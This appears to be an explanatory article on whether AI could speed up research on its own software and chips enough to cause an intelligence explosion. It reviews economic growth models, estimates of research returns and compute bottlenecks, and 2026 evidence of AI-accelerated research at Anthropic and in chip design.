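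## Whether AI can speed up the growth of its own inputs

AI has already made it much cheaper to trace neurons. If it could similarly speed up research on chips and AI software, better AI would help produce the chips and software needed to make still better AI. Growth in computing power and software would then no longer depend only on human researchers.

### From steady doubling to shrinking doublings

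An intelligence explosion requires more than steady doubling. In models of one, the growth rate must keep rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Chip engineers already use computers, but faster computers don't make the engineers themselves think faster. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky 2008) compares using computers to design chips to buying a single bond and spending the interest, which raises a person's income once and then has no further effect. Yudkowsky guessed, without figures from Intel, that its engineers would need about 19 months for each doubling instead of 18 if they had to use ten-year-old computers. When a reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on such machines, he replied that clusters of them would do, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technology might be harder.

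The result changes if the researchers are software running on the chips, as in the speed explosion that Chalmers described. Papworth's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005) quotes Yudkowsky's short version from the 1990s, in which computing speed doubles every two years of work.

| Doubling | Researchers' speed | Research time they experience | Calendar time | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
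| 1 | 1× | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 2× | 2 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3 | 4× | 2 years | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 8× | 2 years | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 10 | 512× | 2 years | 1.4 days | just under 4 years |

The calendar times form a geometric series:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 years

If the researchers received faster chips continuously instead of at the end of each doubling, the total would be 2 / ln 2, or 2.9 years.

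A temporary obstacle could delay the researchers before physical limits ended the series, but the faster they worked, the less calendar time they would lose. After five doublings, a problem that takes ten years of research would delay them by about four months. This assumes that their laboratories and factories speed up as much as their thinking does. Yudkowsky's scenario includes robots that improve at the same rate as the chips, and he called the whole scenario unrealistic.

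Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had worked out a similar case in which money buys more AI researchers instead of faster ones. He used two equations:

dc/dt = R x and d(ln x)/dt = A c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. Both c and x start at 1. Solomonoff set A so that a community of constant size would double x every four years. A larger community improves computers faster, and better computers let the same spending add more AI researchers to it.

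In this model, c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive level of spending. This takes 4.6 years if a year's budget at starting prices buys AI equal to the whole human community (R = 1), 11 years with a tenth of that budget, and 21.5 years with a hundredth. Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 artificial scientists would cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices they would cost $100 million, and with spending of $10 million a year from then on, c would become infinite 11 years later. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but still expected the scientific community to grow at least a hundredfold by then.

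Bloom and colleagues found that the chip industry needed more and more researchers to keep doubling at the same pace. This contradicts Solomonoff and Yudkowsky, who both assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of research.

### Why growth accelerates when r exceeds 1

Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. In one common notation it is

dA/dt = δ E^λ A^(1−β)

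where A is the level of a technology, E is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people who work in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = δ E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises. Suppose now that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that A is the efficiency of its software. Doubling A lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A, and

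g ∝ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows.

Forecasters can estimate r from the past, before AI does any of the research. When a technology has grown steadily for a long time, the growth of research effort must have just cancelled the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. This means that

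r = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

or the number of times the technology doubles when research effort doubles.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simple example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. Each doubling also doubles the number of researchers. If the second doubling needs six papers, two researchers take three months, and if the third needs 18, four researchers take 4.5 months. If the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes 1.5 months. If each later doubling also takes three-quarters as long as the one before, the infinite series ends after eight months.

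If parallel work causes no duplication, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. In the table, the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | First four doublings (days) | Sum of the infinite series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 30, 40, 54, 73 | No limit |
| 1 | 2 times | 30, 30, 30, 30 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 30, 27, 24, 21 | About 9 months |
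| 3 | 1.3 times | 30, 19, 12, 8 | Under 3 months |

Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought thinks such a fast start is possible because the chips used to train the first fully capable AI researcher could run a great many copies of it.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also argue for rapid progress without relying on r. They estimate that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does about as much cognitive work as people, total effort would therefore start growing far faster than it ever has. This is a strong argument for a speed-up, but part of the growth they project comes from buying more chips. They also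 treat work by many weak AIs as a substitute for work by a few strong ones, an assumption Tadepalli rejects.

### Estimates of r for software and chips

Tadepalli collected estimates of r for software. The table adds computer vision figures that Forethought takes from Epoch AI.

| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
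| Computer vision, with adjustments for abilities other than efficiency | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (newer estimate) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (Epoch AI) | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are slightly above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1, so the data do not show whether software alone could sustain an acceleration. Researchers usually measured research effort by counting people, although AI developers' computing power also grew quickly. If larger experiments produced part of the progress, extra researchers with no extra chips would achieve less than these estimates imply.

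For chips, r is much higher. According to Bloom and colleagues' figures, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, or once every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is about 4.2 doublings, so r is 5.2. Forethought's estimate is similar, at about five doublings of price-performance for each doubling of research inputs. Those inputs include laboratories and equipment as well as people, so r for researchers' work alone would be lower, but Forethought still expects it to exceed 1.

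With r at 5.2, each doubling in Yudkowsky's example would take 57% as long as the one before, and the whole series would take 4.7 years instead of four. The growing difficulty of chip research, which he and Solomonoff left out, therefore makes little difference.

Delays matter far more. Suppose a two-year doubling consists of one year of research and one year of adapting factories and making the new chips, and faster thinking shortens only the research. If each generation has to wait for the previous one, the doublings take 2, 1.6, 1.3 and 1.2 years, and never less than one. Progress would level off at twice its original speed. Manufacturers can develop several generations at once, and AI might shorten the factory work, so the minimum could be lower. But it depends on construction and production times, which r does not measure.

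Yudkowsky uses an example from nuclear physics to show how much delays can matter. In the first self-sustaining artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each generation of neutrons was on average 1.0006 times as large as the one before. The reaction doubled every two minutes because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late. With the same growth factor but no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

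### Three feedback loops and their delays

Forethought divides the ways AI could improve its own inputs into three loops. The probabilities in the table are its rough estimates of how likely each loop is to accelerate on its own once AI does all the work, ignoring regulation and conflict. The last column gives estimates of how much each loop could multiply effective compute before reaching physical limits.

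| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of accelerating | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Training a new model: about 3 months | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, chip makers and their equipment suppliers | Adapting factories and making the chips: many months | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, including mining the materials | Building new factories: years | 80% | 10^5-fold |

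The software loop has the shortest delay but is the least likely to accelerate. Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because the work happens entirely on computers and AI companies can record their own employees' work as training data. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge is passed between specialists outside AI companies, and testing an idea takes physical experiments. Automating chip production also requires capable robots.

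Chip production is the most likely to accelerate because robots that can build factories and more robots can expand production without new ideas. Doubling the number of robots doubles what they can build, unless materials run short, and if the robots also improve, output more than doubles. Forethought estimates a 75% chance of acceleration if AI automates chip technology as well as software, and 90% if it also automates chip production.

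The speed of an explosion would depend on which feedback loops it needed. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but making enough of the new chips to match the existing stock takes about a year, judging by the growth in Nvidia's sales. Forethought describes one scenario in which software improves about a thousandfold before the easy gains run out, and further progress has to wait for better chips and more factories. In another, AI progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and takes a long time to become extremely fast. Both scenarios include an intelligence explosion, but people would have years of warning.

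The estimates of room to grow are very uncertain. For software, Forethought assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10^29 FLOP to train, compared with about 10^24 for a person's learning. Matching the brain would therefore improve training efficiency by five orders of magnitude. The other seven orders of magnitude in the estimate come from a guess about how much better than the brain software could be.

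### Whether researchers' work can replace computing

Software research also uses computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, most researchers might have to wait to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combined research computing K and researchers' work L into total research effort:

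F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets the relative importance of computing. The table shows how total effort changes when the number of researchers grows 100-fold, computing stays fixed, and γ is one half.

| σ | Increase in effort with 100 times the researchers | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | No limit |
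| 2.58 | 35-fold | No limit |

If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. An explosion still requires r to exceed 1. If σ equals 1, the condition is stricter, because only the researchers' share of the effort grows. If σ is below 1, effort can only grow to a limit, so an explosion would require ideas to get so much easier to find that a fixed number of human researchers could already cause one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

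They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will choose inputs so that

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/p)

where H is the number of staff, w is their wage and p is the price of computing. If companies respond strongly when computing gets cheaper compared with wages, σ is high. This gave an estimate of 2.58, meaning that researchers can easily replace computing.

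Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. Each such experiment takes more computing power as the largest model grows. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

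The two results differ because the price of a unit of computing fell relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Companies shifted their spending towards computing throughout. They would do this if computing could replace staff and was getting cheaper, as it was when measured in operations. They would also do it if they could not do without computing and it was getting more expensive, as it was when measured in experiments.

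Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points, some wages came from job advertisements, and the staff numbers included people who did no research. They also had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This would distort σ if the fraction changed over time, but not if it was constant at some other value. In the model based on experiments, the assumption means that no company's number of possible experiments ever changed, so Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. One result counts against the simpler model. If that model were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed σ, but it changed σ completely.

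The dispute is about whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Forethought replies to the bottleneck argument that better algorithms make experiments need less computing, so the same chips could run more of them. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms help the leading models just as much, so the number of experiments at the leading scale stays the same. A company that can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of that size can do a thousand times as many. AI would therefore ease the bottleneck if it were better than people at predicting large results from small ones. OpenAI has found that many ideas work only at small scale, which shows that such predictions are hard for people. Nobody has published an experiment that tests the bottleneck directly by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing.

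### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid having to describe the whole research process. Published in September, their paper asks how much a small improvement in AI comes back as further improvement. The loop sustains an acceleration without more staff or chips if

r × a × b > 1

Here a is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI ability, and b is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). Cunningham and colleagues measured ability on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where b is about 6.5. They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if each point on the index raised research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

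They compared this threshold with a rough estimate for Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points, that gain is 9% per point, so the loop was a little over half as strong as the threshold requires.

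The result depends heavily on r. With Epoch AI's best guess that algorithms improve tenfold a year, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimated for Anthropic. But that estimate is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and staff are only one input to research. An earlier estimate put salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If only that third became four times as productive, total research effort would rise by a factor of about 1.6, or 3% a point, which is well below either threshold.

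The average also obscures a trend, because AI probably contributed much more to research over the last few points than over the first few. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, and a company would be unlikely to allow that if it gained little from the AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

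Even if AI speeds up its own improvement, the acceleration might be brief or narrow. Suppose two necessary steps use equal amounts of computing and AI improves only one of them. However efficient that step becomes, total efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They also expect AI to improve fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, and perhaps much more slowly at work that depends on judgement. Algorithms that help only in larger training runs would also limit the gains, because the developer would still have to wait for more chips.

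More capable AI can also increase its own inputs by earning money. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and more revenue pays for more chips, data and staff. This weakens the objection that computing power is fixed, but the inputs can grow only as fast as customers spend, lenders provide money and builders finish data centres. Local opposition alone led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

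### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, divides research into many tasks that cannot easily substitute for one another. AI can do some of them, and people have to do the rest. Tadepalli defines efficiency as how much work a chip can do on the tasks AI has taken over, and capability as the share of tasks AI can do.

An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster while the human tasks hold up everything else. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. The return that governs long-run growth is the smaller of

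efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

where σ now measures how easily one research task can replace another. An explosion occurs if both exceed 1.

Tadepalli estimated efficiency returns of 1.07 by dividing efficiency's yearly logarithmic growth rate, 0.92, by that of research staff, 0.86. Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so he estimated capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. The horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributed 46% of its growth to software and estimated from METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. With σ at 0.61, these figures give capability returns of 3.45.

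On these central estimates an explosion would occur, but it would not if the efficiency returns were about 6% lower. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

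Tadepalli says the 49% is not a probability, and the model's limitations would make it a poor one. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so if Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck is real, an explosion is less likely than his results suggest. The time horizons also come from 96 well-defined tasks, which may be easier to automate than the rest of research. On the other hand, the model can represent AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency, and it assumes that people always keep some share of the work.

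His results look more favourable to an explosion than those of Cunningham and colleagues, but the two papers are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much the AI of 2025 and 2026 had added to research, while he asked where growth would lead if AI kept taking over tasks at its recent pace. A feedback loop that is too weak to cause an explosion today can become strong enough as AI does more of the work.

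### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR, which Anthropic gave access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. METR also found that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

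This is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, and METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but it does not establish that the loop sustains itself. Progress could double in speed once, as AI takes over the easier half of the work, and then continue at the new rate. Anthropic was also quadrupling its spending on computing every year, so the estimate does not show what would have happened with a fixed number of chips. The finding also covers well-specified tasks, the kind on which Cunningham and colleagues expected the fastest gains.

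Anthropic has published several measurements of its own.

| Measurement | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude wrote, September 2026 | Over 90% of the company's contributions | Writing code is only part of research |
| Code contributed per engineer per day, third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times the 2024 level | More code is not always more progress |
| Research and development work that Claude led, August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic's own models did the rating |
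| Choosing the next step in research, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time | Single decisions, not whole projects |

Engineers contributed about 45 times as much code, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026, but the models improved only about twice as fast. Although the periods do not match exactly, the gap is large enough to suggest that something other than writing code now limits progress, such as computing power for experiments or deciding what to try.

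The 26% is closer to the input for Tadepalli's model, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's study of its own model development covers 378 kinds of task, each weighted by the time staff spend on it and rated by how far AI has automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so he could not use the data. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but if the remaining tasks are harder to automate, the next 26 percentage points could take much longer.

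In November 2026 Anthropic said that it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than anything it had observed in current ones, so the announcement is partly a forecast. To show that the loop sustained itself, a developer would have to find that progress kept speeding up while its staff and computing power stayed constant, and no company has an incentive to hold them constant.

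### AI in chip design

AI also contributes to hardware, so far on a much smaller scale. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a program that arranges the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that takes engineers months. Google has used it, under the name AlphaChip, for several generations of its AI chips. Other researchers reported in 2023 that older methods did as well or better, and Google replied that the researchers had not first trained the program on earlier chips. Google's use of the program shows that AI can do part of the design work, but it is unclear how much the program improved the chips.

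In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and test many versions of a program. It found a way to remove unnecessary parts from a circuit that multiplies matrices, and Google's engineers adopted the change for a future chip. It also found improvements that, according to Whitfill and Wu, cut the training time of a language model by 1%. A language model therefore helped to speed up the training of language models. But the price-performance of AI chips grows 49% a year, so a 1% saving equals about nine days of that growth.

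In these examples, AI speeds up design, which is one of the shorter steps in bringing out a new chip. A manufacturer still has to produce the chips in large numbers. The main bottleneck in 2026 was high-bandwidth memory, and better chip layouts don't help companies build memory factories sooner.
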